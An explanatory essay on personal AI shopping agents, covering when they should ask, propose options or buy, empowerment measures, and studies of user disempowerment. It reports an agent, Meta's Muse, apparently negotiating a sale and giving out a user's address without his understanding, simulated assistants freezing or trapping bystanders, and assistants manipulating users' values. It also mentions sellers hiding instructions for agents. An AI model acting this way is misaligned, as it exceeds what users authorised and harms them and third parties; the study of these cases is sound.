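# Empowerment and manipulation in personal AI agents: when an assistant should ask, propose options or decide for the user

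## What a delegated agent does and the three ways it can proceed

A personal AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out everyday tasks for one person, such as shopping, booking travel, sending email, disputing a bill or canceling a subscription. At many points in a task, either the user or the agent decides what happens next. An agent that asks about every decision saves its user little work, but one that never asks may spend the user's money on something the user did not want or that suits the seller better than the user.

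### From finding things to doing them

A delegated agent is an AI system that a user has given a task and the means to act on it, such as a payment method or access to an account. Older tools lack those means. A search engine returns a list of pages for a query. A recommender, such as the system that picks the next song on a streaming service, ranks items based on past behaviour, often without a query. A chatbot can compare two products and argue for one of them. In each case, a person still has to judge the output and act on it. A chatbot becomes a delegated agent when a user gives it a saved card and a browser it can operate, even if the underlying language model stays the same.

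In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, a position paper from Spotify, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) describe the older form of recommendation as an implicit contract in which the system optimises and the user evaluates. They argue that agents unsettle this contract because the recipient of a recommendation may now be another program, which parses product data, checks it against constraints and pays. Without a human reader, there is no one to scroll past a top result they dislike, a safeguard that nobody had to design.

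### Asking, proposing and acting

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Buy me wireless headphones for the train, up to $200." The agent has the user's card, delivery address and order history. It narrows its search to three options: an over-ear pair with strong noise cancelling for $190, an in-ear pair for $130, and a light over-ear pair marked down to $110 that the shop won't take back. The user has never owned noise-cancelling headphones and doesn't know whether the heavier pair would bother them after an hour.

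The agent can ask the user a clarifying question to learn a preference or constraint it needs for the task. Here the obvious question is whether the user wants over-ear or in-ear headphones, and the answer would rule out at least one candidate. Answering takes a few seconds of the user's attention, and the order is delayed if the user is in a meeting. The user also may not have an answer; this user, for example, would be guessing if the agent asked about weight.

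The agent can propose one or more concrete options and let the user choose. When the user sees the $190 pair beside the $110 pair, with the weights and return terms, they may discover a preference that no question would have drawn out, but they see only what the agent includes in the proposal.

The agent can also act by ordering the $130 pair. This takes none of the user's time if the guess is right, but if it is wrong, the user has to send the pair back. If the agent had ordered the marked-down pair instead, the user couldn't have returned it.

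Most errands mix these moves. An agent might ask one question and then buy, or fill a cart on its own and show the result. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale for agents that start work nobody has requested. Its levels are "prepare" (gather material without presenting it or changing anything), "suggest" (present it for review) and "execute" (act without further confirmation). "Suggest" and "execute" correspond to proposing and acting. "Prepare" comes before any of the moves, and the scale has no separate level for asking.

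Their experiments give some reason to think that choosing the right move is a separate skill from doing the task well. They ran 23 combinations of model and supporting software through simulated scenarios lasting seven to ten days, with simulated users who differed in how far they wanted the agent to go. Scores for doing useful work correctly were only weakly correlated (r = 0.34) with scores for stopping at the level the user preferred. In a companion study with 30 human participants, trust dropped sharply after a single intervention at the wrong level, even when the outcome was correct. The study was small and relied on scenarios, but its result is consistent with the headphones case, where a user can like the pair and still resent that the agent bought it.

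### From recommendation to purchase

A purchase passes through several steps, and the agent can ask, propose options or decide at any of them. When it makes a recommendation, it names a pair it considers suitable. When it makes a shortlist, it narrows the field to a few, so it decides which pairs the user won't see. Putting a pair in the cart is the first commitment, meaning a step inside the transaction rather than advice, though the user can empty the cart without paying anything. At checkout, the agent fills in the address, delivery method and card, and the final total appears. The money moves when the agent makes the purchase, and from then on undoing the decision depends on the seller.

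An approval screen such as "Buy this pair for $190?" is a proposal with a single option, made at the last possible moment. Although it is phrased as a question, the agent learns no preference from it that would help it choose. The agent chose the pair several steps earlier, and the user decides only whether to buy it.

Abdollahpouri and colleagues offer a heuristic for how far an agent should proceed alone, based on three factors: whether the user can state the preference in advance, whether a machine can verify the outcome, and how large and reversible the consequences are. Reordering the usual printer paper does well on all three, so the agent can do it alone. They recommend minimal delegation for buying a dress for a summer wedding, even though they rate the stakes as low, because the buyer forms the preference while looking at dresses. Low stakes are therefore not enough to justify autonomy.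 Headphones fall in between because price, battery life and compatibility are easy to check but comfort is not, and an instruction to buy "the best" pair leaves the agent to decide what "best" means. The heuristic is a reasoned proposal with no data behind it, and it concerns tasks more than people. Two users with the same errand may differ in permission, the furthest step each would let the agent take without checking back, even if the same headphones would suit both.

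### What consumer agents do in December 2026

OpenAI opened Dots, its always-on personal agents, to subscribers on its $20 plan on 2 December 2026. Before that, personal accounts generally needed a plan starting at $100 a month, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example of when the agent waits for approval. Without being prompted, a Dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less and checks the store's price-match policy. It starts a refund request only after the user approves.

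Dots pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which is available only in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) explains that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan, and the wallet replaces the card details with a token. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

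Meta released Muse, a rival personal agent, in the United States in September, with a free tier. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as emails and purchases, and keeps a complete record of what it has done and plans to do. Stripe says that users approve the total in the chat when Muse buys something through Link, Stripe's payment service. A separate program called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Meta executives say in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that Sentinel does not refer everything because people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex, which defeats the purpose. Muse therefore lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them.

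In the headphones task, either agent could search, choose and fill in forms alone but would have to stop before paying. Other companies' agents stop at much the same point. Google's *4 ways to use AI for easier Black Friday and Cyber Monday* describes a tracker that alerts the user when an item falls within budget. The user can then have Google complete the purchase on the merchant's site. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expects most agent transactions to need a consumer's approval at first.

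An agent that stops before payment can still take other consequential steps. In September a Muse user named Matt Robb posted screenshots of the agent handling a Facebook Marketplace listing for him. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and Robb did not realise that anyone was coming. When Sood (2026) reported the case in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Meta was still investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on an authorisation Robb had already given. Either finding would be a problem, because even if Robb had authorised these steps, he did not understand what he had authorised.

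Agents' unreliability is another reason for caution. ShellBench tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on everyday agent tasks drawn from more than ten million anonymised real interactions. The most advanced of these models failed more than a third of the time, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by 凤凰网's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026).

### What people say they would hand over

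The companies' caution roughly matches what people report wanting. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026, all with some experience of AI. The survey used 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life. Each respondent evaluated one randomly chosen scenario from each area, for a total of 2,601 evaluations. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

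Full delegation was the least common answer, at 15.0% of responses, followed by no delegation at 16.0%. The other answers were a little (17.7%), a moderate amount (25.6%) and a lot (25.8%). On a scale from 0 to 4, travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health the lowest, at 1.51. People were more divided on personal finance than its average of 2.07 suggests, with 17.0% of responses in favor of delegating the entire task and 18.7% in favor of delegating none of it.

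Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of delegation tested. Each additional point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with almost half a point more delegation, after adjustment for the other factors. Concern about privacy had no independent association with delegation. Neither did the amount of collaboration respondents thought a task needed, so wanting to stay involved does not seem to mean wanting the agent to do less.

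Wheeler and colleagues also asked respondents who were open to some automation how the system should do the task. They interpreted the answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. Some answers fit that description exactly, such as one from a respondent who wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another respondent, asked about cancelling subscriptions, was content to let the agent go ahead and show proof afterwards. The counts are weaker evidence for bounded autonomy. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% described help or collaboration and 48.0% described the agent doing the task itself, with a quarter describing both, but only 8.8% explicitly reserved review, approval or a final decision. The question did not mention approval, so answers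 that left it out don't show whether the respondent would want it.

The survey is indirect evidence about shopping. None of its nine areas was shopping, and the closest tasks were errands like booking travel and managing subscriptions. The sample leaned towards enthusiasts, with 61.9% holding a positive view of AI and 88.2% calling themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. Respondents also imagined a system that could do the whole task, which is a generous assumption given agents' failure rates on ShellBench. The general public would probably delegate less to today's products.

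### Whose errand it is

At least four parties have a stake in how the headphones task ends. The user wants a comfortable pair at a fair price, or perhaps no pair at all if nothing suits. The agent's developer wants subscriptions and possibly a commission on what the agent buys. Muse carries no advertising, and Meta says it does not share conversations with its ad systems, but it told Axios it was exploring commerce as a source of revenue. The platform, meaning the marketplace or payment service that handles the purchase, generally gains when a sale goes through. Stripe, for example, promotes Link to businesses partly on its higher conversion rate, the proportion of shoppers who end up buying. The seller wants the agent to choose its headphones. Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect sellers to try to influence agents, as they once did search engines, with inflated product data or hidden instructions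 aimed at the language model.

These roles can overlap. Amazon describes Rufus, its shopping assistant, as able to recommend products, compare them and buy them for the customer, so the same company builds the agent and runs the shop. The roles can also conflict, since some retailers ban agents from their sites. Human brokers face similar conflicts of interest, and the law has rules for them. A newer development is that a single system can choose the question, draw up the shortlist and make the purchase for a very large number of customers at once.

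This raises the question of which decisions the user should keep, which the agent can make, and at which step the agent should come back to the user. It also raises the question of what the user has to know for that division to work in their favour. The headphones example suggests we can't simply say that an agent empowers people who know what it is doing and harms people who don't. A user may know that the developer earns a commission on the $190 pair and approve the purchase, yet never learn that the agent left a better pair off the list.

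## What it means for an agent to empower its user

Ines has told her agent to reorder laundry detergent whenever the house runs low, and she would be glad never to think about it again. Paul has told his agent to choose a gift for his cousin's wedding in three weeks, spend up to $150, and have it sent to the couple. A developer could advertise either agent as empowering, but the word can mean at least four things, and whether the claim is true depends on which one is meant.

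### Four things called empowerment

In marketing, empowerment mostly means getting what one wants with less effort. André, Carmon and colleagues (2017), in *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that marketers, researchers and policy makers generally assume that making it easier to search and decide empowers consumers. Both agents can do well by that standard. Ines has clean clothes and one less chore, and Paul has done his duty if the gift arrives on time and the couple like it. But the standard doesn't cover how people come to want things. If the agent talked Ines into wanting a more expensive brand that pays the agent's developer a commission, she would still be getting what she wants, though many people would call that manipulation.

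Empowerment can also mean having more options open. Ines loses none as long as she can cancel the standing order, but she would lose some if the agent signed her up for a year's supply at a discount. Paul loses his options when the gift ships. Neither of them asked for more options, though, and Ines would find a weekly list of detergents a nuisance.

A user who delegates choices may slowly lose the skill and habit of choosing. Bartholomew and Becher argue in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that consumer spending cultivates habits of evaluation and judgment that the rest of society draws on. Ines will forget what detergent costs, but that hurts her only if the price rises and nobody is watching it. If Paul lets his agent choose every gift for ten years, he may get worse at noticing what his friends and family like, a skill he needs for more than shopping.

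Finally, a person can have power in the sense of acting on their own values. Most people's choice of detergent doesn't express their values, but suppose Ines avoids products tested on animals and never thought to mention it. An agent that buys on price alone may act against her values even though she is content with the result. Paul wants his gift to reflect what he knows and feels about the couple, but his agent could pick something they love that reflects neither.

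It makes sense to say that a delegated agent empowers a person when it leaves them better able to reach their own goals. Satisfying a want then counts only if the want is really the person's own, and options and skills count as means. How much these means matter depends on the errand. Ines doesn't need a range of detergents to choose from or any expertise in them, while Paul probably needs some part in choosing the gift.

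### Options counted in bits

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, use "empowerment" for something narrower that they can calculate. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define it as the maximum mutual information between an agent's action and its future states, where the "agent" can be a person:

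E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here A is the person's action, S′ is the state of the world some steps later, and p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know which action the person took. The difference is how much knowing the action reduces the uncertainty. Because we take the maximum over all possible p(a), the result depends on what the person could bring about, regardless of what they tend to do.

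Suppose Paul can order any of eight gifts, and whatever he orders arrives. Knowing his action leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero, and H(S′) is largest when he is equally likely to pick each gift. His empowerment is therefore log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If his agent cuts the list to two and he can't order the others, it falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the agent orders the same gift whatever he replies, it is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the shop ignores his order and ships one of the eight at random, H(S′) is 3 bits but so is H(S′ | A), so his empowerment is zero even though the outcome varies.

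Paul may still be right to prefer one bit to three. Suppose five of the eight gifts would arrive after the wedding and the couple already own a sixth. An agent that removes those six helps him, even though it leaves him with two fewer bits. The formula doesn't account for what he wants, so he would also have one bit if the agent had kept two of the late gifts and removed the good ones.

Choosing also takes effort, and having more options can increase that effort. André and colleagues describe an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper in which a tasting booth with 24 jams attracted more people than one with 6, but the smaller range led to more purchases. The effect may occur only when people don't know the products, which is roughly Paul's position when he looks at a page of kitchenware.

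Botti, Orfali and Iyengar found a much graver example when they interviewed parents whose babies had died in intensive care. In France, doctors decided whether to continue life support, while in the United States the parents had to make the final decision. The French parents reported less distress and coped better with their grief. Most were grateful to the doctors, though some wished they had been more involved themselves. The two countries differ in other ways that could affect grief, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of choosing, but the American parents did express anger at having to decide.

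People sometimes want an option removed because they don't trust themselves with it. André and colleagues imagine a recovering smoker who keeps seeing cigarette ads because an advertising system uses her purchase history. If she told a shopping agent never to buy cigarettes, she would have fewer reachable outcomes but a better chance of living as she wants to.

The measure makes more sense when the agent doesn't know what the person wants. If Paul's agent doesn't know the couple's taste, keeping all eight gifts available is reasonable. The agent has less reason to do so once Paul mentions that the couple cooks.

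### Assistants trained on the measure, and the people around them

The measure appeals to developers training assistants largely because they can reward an assistant for raising someone's empowerment without first working out the person's goals. Yang and colleagues write that Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024) built assistants around approximations of empowerment because the exact quantity is intractable in complex environments. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) had an assistant maximise the number of choices available to another agent, which is simpler to compute because it depends only on that agent's states and not on its actions.

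The assistance methods that Yang and colleagues build on use "effective empowerment", which drops the maximum and measures mutual information under the person's actual pattern of behaviour. This changes the result for someone with settled habits. Ines buys the same detergent every time, so her actions don't vary and her effective empowerment over the detergent shelf is zero bits, even though she could pick another brand tomorrow. An assistant trained to increase effective empowerment would get no reward for serving her habit well.

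Yang and colleagues trained assistants of this kind and examined what happened to a third party. In the simulations, a user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square and get a new goal when they reach it. One type of assistant receives a reward at every step equal to the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps. A second type infers the user's goal and is rewarded for helping with it. Neither is rewarded or penalised for what happens to the bystander. The researchers say an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment over the episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

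They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
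| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The full range is 27% to 96%, but the range for assistants trained on empowerment is only 27% to 56%. The 96% figure comes from the goal-inferring assistant that could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise around the user's goal and froze the bystander to remove that noise. Other assistants did harm less directly. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal square. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them never helped the user.

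In 106 layouts, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals under this joint reward.

These are toy worlds with bystanders who never adapt, and the definition counts any drop, however small, so we can't infer from the percentages how often shopping agents will harm other people. The results do show that an assistant can harm someone without aiming to, simply because its reward leaves that person out. Yang and colleagues give the everyday example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. Paul's agent could similarly hold three items on the couple's gift registry while he makes up his mind, which would give him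 more bits but leave the other guests fewer gifts to choose from.

### Beliefs, judgments and actions that are one's own

An account that starts from a person's values can explain why losing options is sometimes harmless. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions are inconsistent with their values. They define values as lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, so a refusal to buy animal-tested products could qualify, but a liking for one brand of detergent would not.

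Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead them to believe the area is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or it might pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about. In a third case, the person knows the facts and values the forest but is short of time, so they ask the assistant to draft a public comment. If they submit a draft that misstates their position, through error or manipulation, they have acted against their own values even though nobody has deceived them about the forest or changed what they care about.

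The public comment is the closest of the three to what a delegated agent does. Sharma and colleagues add in a footnote that "actions" include those someone else takes on a person's behalf, which covers Paul's gift and Ines's detergent. The person in the public comment example can still write their own, so preserving a skill isn't enough to prevent the harm. Sharma and colleagues also don't count every lost skill as harmful, and they see no disempowerment in someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They accept deferring to someone else, too, unless it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that don't fit one's values.

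To see how often such things happen, they analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic at the time. Transcripts rarely show a person's real values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Language models rated each relevant conversation on each of the three dimensions, using a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which is fairly loose agreement on a scale with only four levels.

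About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, which was the most common severe rating. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development. The researchers also found signs that the harm had occurred, for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. The latter included people who had sent romantic messages written by the assistant and then said things like "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably too low, since few people go back and tell a chatbot that they regret what they did or believed.

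A separate analysis used conversations that people had rated thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average on all three dimensions. When there were signs that a person had acted against their values, ratings fell well below average. But when someone seemed to have adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average, presumably because the person didn't know it was false. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. Even so, a developer who trains an agent on customer satisfaction could easily miss this kind of harm.

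All of this evidence comes from conversations, and it transfers imperfectly to purchases. Under the rating scheme, help with low-stakes or technical tasks has no potential for distorted action, and that includes buying Ines's detergent. The severe level describes a user who "outsources many decisions and actions across domains", which is close to what companies now sell as an always-on agent. A satisfied customer could fit that description without being harmed. Sharma and colleagues compare this to visiting a doctor, who has great power over the patient's treatment and beliefs. Whether that power harms the patient depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's best interest as the patient sees it.

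### Asking and deferring as support for agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests the assistant's behaviour rather than its effects on the user. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment, and it tests six behaviours that should support that capacity: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries.

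For each behaviour, a language model wrote a large set of messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 of the best and most varied and gave them to 25 models. Another language model then scored the replies, starting at 10 points and deducting points for each fault on a fixed list. When 468 people judged a sample of the same replies, the scoring model agreed with their average judgment better than individual people did (0.58 against 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). This is reassuring about the scoring model's consistency, but people agreed little with one another, which suggests that they don't share one idea of what supports agency.

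Asking counts as support because every message in that part of the test leaves out something crucial. A model could guess or write a long answer that covers every possibility, but a question keeps the result tied to what the user intends. A model loses four points if its questions miss the most important unknown. The models averaged 24.2%, the lowest result for any behaviour. Twelve older models scored under 10%, while four of the newest tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. Even those four are now more than a year old.

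The argument for deferring to the user rests on what philosophers call sourcehood, the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of their actions. In these tests, the user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. The user also gives reasons why the model should decide, such as stress. A model supports the user's agency by handing the decision back. Models typically expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models had an average score of 59.5%, and xAI's had 17.8%.

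We can't tell from either result whether an agent should keep asking Ines about detergent. Every message in the asking test leaves out something crucial, so a model can't lose points for asking when it already knows enough. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions, and they warn developers against treating the scores as a target. The other result concerns deferring to the user, which is a safeguard for major decisions like leaving a job.

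The test of value manipulation is closer to shopping. The user states an unusual value, such as a devotion to palindromes, and must choose between honouring it and gaining something people conventionally value, such as money. A model loses points if it steers the user towards the money. If Ines insisted on detergent in green bottles and accepted the higher price, an agent would support her agency by buying the green bottle. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on this test, at 25.1%, so an assistant that leaves big decisions to the user may still steer them towards the purchase it considers sensible.

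### Whether choosing has value in itself

Suppose Paul's agent picks exactly the gift he would have picked. He has what he wanted, his beliefs are accurate and the gift fits his values, but he may still have lost something by not choosing it himself. Bartholomew (2026), in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, gives several reasons. People enjoy the wait between choosing a thing and receiving it, sometimes more than the thing itself. Buying fair-trade coffee or cruelty-free cosmetics lets them exercise ethical judgment in small ways. The effort of imagining what another person would like is part of a gift, and Bartholomew fears that without it the gift becomes "a delivery rather than a meaningful gesture of attention and care".

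André and colleagues cite experiments by Botti and McGill in which people were more satisfied with things they consumed for pleasure when they had chosen them themselves than when an expert had. They also describe a well-known nursing home study by Langer and Rodin. Staff told some residents that they were responsible for their own well-being and gave them a plant to look after. These residents became more alert and active, while those told that the staff were responsible for them did not. Several things changed at once for the residents, so the study is better evidence for the benefits of a general sense of control than for the benefits of choosing any particular product.

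People will give up something they like in order to feel that they chose freely. Bartholomew mentions an experiment in which people booking travel deliberately picked options that went against their stated preferences once they were told that their choices were predictable. Bartholomew doesn't name the researchers, but the result closely resembles one from "Threatening free will", which Schrift, Wertenbroch, André and Frank presented in 2017 and which André and colleagues describe in more detail. People who believed that a computer program could predict their choices from their measured preferences chose options they liked less. People who were told instead that the program could determine how consistent their choices were with those preferences stuck with their favourites. So did people who only had to rank the options, even when they knew about the predictions. The urge to defy the program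 therefore seems to arise only when people are making a choice.

This shows that people value independence enough to accept an option they like less. It is weaker evidence that choosing is good for them, because they ended up with something worse by their own ranking. It also complicates the idea that users gain power by knowing what an agent is doing, since people who didn't know about the prediction would have taken the option they preferred. An agent that presents a purchase with "I knew you'd want this" may be telling the truth and still push its user towards a worse choice.

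### Delegating as a choice

Ines could fairly reply that she has chosen to stop choosing detergent. In their work on autonomy in human–AI interactions, Sankaran and colleagues draw on self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation. Under this theory, people are autonomous when their conscious self initiates and endorses their choices, decisions and actions. This definition doesn't require a person to carry out every step. Someone who hires an accountant or lets a friend order dinner can fully endorse the arrangement. If Ines has decided that detergent doesn't deserve her attention, an agent that keeps asking about it overrides her decision, even if the questions sound respectful.

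I have no good answer to this reply in the case of detergent, but it doesn't justify everything an agent might do afterwards. People endorse handing over a task only to the extent that they understand what they are handing over. Matt Robb may have given Meta's Muse permission to handle his Marketplace listing, but he didn't realise that this could end with a stranger coming to his home. Circumstances also change. If Ines's usual brand disappears and the agent switches to one that costs twice as much, we can infer little about whether she would accept the new one from her decision in January to stop thinking about detergent. Her continued satisfaction wouldn't prove that she would, since people gave high ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have picked up false beliefs.

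Paul can delegate freely too, but part of the gift is that he thought about it, and he can't delegate that. He could have the agent check prices, delivery dates and the registry, then choose from what it finds. How much he minds giving up that choice may depend on when the agent steps in. Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022) provide evidence that people are more willing to let someone else choose when they haven't yet made up their own minds. Paul might thank the agent for choosing a lamp if he had no idea what to give, but resent it if he had already settled on a casserole dish.

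## When a question is worth the interruption

Ines wants no questions about detergent, but Paul would probably welcome one or two about his cousin's gift. A question takes up a person's attention, so an agent should ask it only if the answer is likely to spare them something worse. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out when that is the case.

### The basic rule

Take the user who wants wireless headphones for the train. Suppose the agent's best guess is the in-ear pair, and the guess is right with probability p. A wrong pair costs the user L, which covers the disappointment, the trouble of returning it and any money lost. If the agent buys without asking, the user's expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks "over-ear or in-ear?" and the answer settles the matter, the user loses only c, the cost of being asked. The agent should therefore ask when

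(1 − p)L > c

L and c need a common unit, so let 1 be the value of the right pair to the user. With p = 0.6 and L = 0.6, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so a question is worth asking if c is below 0.24. A few seconds of attention should fall well below that limit. If the order history shows that the user has always bought in-ear headphones, p might be 0.9, and the limit falls to 0.06. If p is 0.6 but free returns reduce L to 0.1, the limit is 0.04, which is lower than when the agent knew the user's habits, even though it still guesses wrong four times in ten.

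The agent has to estimate all three numbers and can get them wrong. If it estimates p at 0.9 when the true value is 0.6, it will skip every question with c between 0.06 and 0.24, even though the user would have wanted to be asked. The value of c also depends on the moment, since the same question is a bigger nuisance in a meeting than on the sofa.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

This approach comes from research on office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

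Horvitz gave each of these a utility for the case where the user wants the service and another for the case where they don't. The expected utility of acting is

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

where p is now the probability that the user wants the service. Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form, and the program picks whichever comes out highest. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants an appointment and 0.2 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.2 and 1, and asking is worth 0.8 and 0.6. The program should then do nothing when p is below 40%, ask when it is between 40% and about 67%, and act when it is higher. These two thresholds move with the situation. When the user is deep in other work, an unwanted appointment window is more annoying, so the program needs more confidence before it acts.

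Doing nothing is hardly an option in the headphones case, because the user has asked for a purchase. The option matters again when an agent starts work that nobody requested, like the Dot that noticed a lower price for a television.

LookOut could also do less when it was uncertain. If it couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar to the most likely week and left the rest to the user. It also waited before offering help, because Horvitz found that people took longer to welcome an offer when the email was long.

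### Questions that could change the choice

In the basic rule, the answer reveals exactly what the user wants. Most questions reveal less. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the general version, which compares the best choice now with the best choice after each possible answer:

value of a question = average value of the best choice after the answer − value of the best choice now

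The agent weighs each question's benefit against the burden it puts on the user. It asks the question with the largest net benefit, and acts once no question has a positive one. A question has no benefit if every answer would lead to the same purchase. Asking the headphones buyer about colour is pointless if all three pairs come only in black, even if the agent has no idea which colour the user prefers.

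Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these quantities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight selection and online shopping. For the shopping task, they removed details from requests, so that an order for a red T-shirt in a particular size became an order for a T-shirt. Agents that always asked a fixed number of questions scored higher as that number rose, then lower once the penalty for each extra question exceeded its benefit. The value-based method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but it failed when the penalty was highest. With a penalty of 0.20 per question in the guessing games, it scored −0.96 while an agent that asked nothing scored 0, so it was still asking too many questions. The experiments also applied the same penalty to the tenth question as to the first, which probably favors the agent.

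Asking can make the result worse. In *Route, Don't Guess*, Gudla, Xiao and colleagues tested 1,500 real Amazon searches with a simulated shopper, scoring the top ten results from 0 to 1 for how well they matched what the shopper wanted. On the quarter of searches where an ordinary search engine did worst, an assistant that looked at the results, asked a targeted question and rewrote the search raised the average score from 0.069 to 0.271. On the easiest quarter, the same process lowered the score by 0.060 because the rewritten searches drifted from the original request. Short searches like "gift for dad" gained most from clarification, while searches like "nike shoes" got slightly worse results.

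### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the user's answer is correct, that only the user knows it, and that the only risk is ending up with the wrong product. It also assumes that the agent chose the question to benefit the user rather than a seller.

People often answer wrongly. Suppose there are only two kinds of headphones and the user's answer is right with probability r. Following the answer raises the chance of a good choice from p to r, so the question is worth (r − p)L. With r = 0.8, the question's value falls from 0.24 to 0.12. With r = 0.6, the question is worth nothing, because the agent's own guess is also right with probability 0.6. The headphones buyer is roughly in this position when asked about weight.

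Even simulated users sometimes give bad answers. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for a range of simulated people, 9% of the answers conflicted with the task. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for other runs in which the agent asked a question. Harder tasks may lead to both more conflicting answers and lower scores, so the answers may not explain the whole gap. Gudla and colleagues tested different simulated shoppers. Results were best when the shopper knew the target product and answered in detail (0.534), and fell to 0.507 when it answered without knowing the product. Most tests of clarifying questions use simulated users closer to the well-informed shopper, which probably makes questions look more useful than they are.

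An agent may also ask for something it could have looked up. The *PersonaCUABench* agents asked 609 questions, of which 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, 24% one the user had left out, and 23% no requirement at all. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, separates details the agent can recover from the user's history from those only the user knows. Without a dedicated clarification stage, even the best agents asked for only 44.3% of what only the user knew. Adding that stage raised this share and the success rate, but also the share of questions that were unnecessary. Simply telling agents to ask more or fewer questions therefore can't fix both the missed questions and the unnecessary ones.

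Finally, an agent may owe the user a question even when it can predict the answer. Suppose the headphones buyer has said, "Show me before you pay", and the agent is 99% sure of the right pair. With L = 0.6, the question is worth 0.006 under the rule, so the agent would usually skip it. But the user reserved the decision, and skipping the question takes it from them even if the agent picks the right pair. Making L larger doesn't fix this, because L counts only when the guess is wrong. We have to add a separate penalty for going ahead without the user, or treat the instruction as a limit the agent may not trade against convenience.

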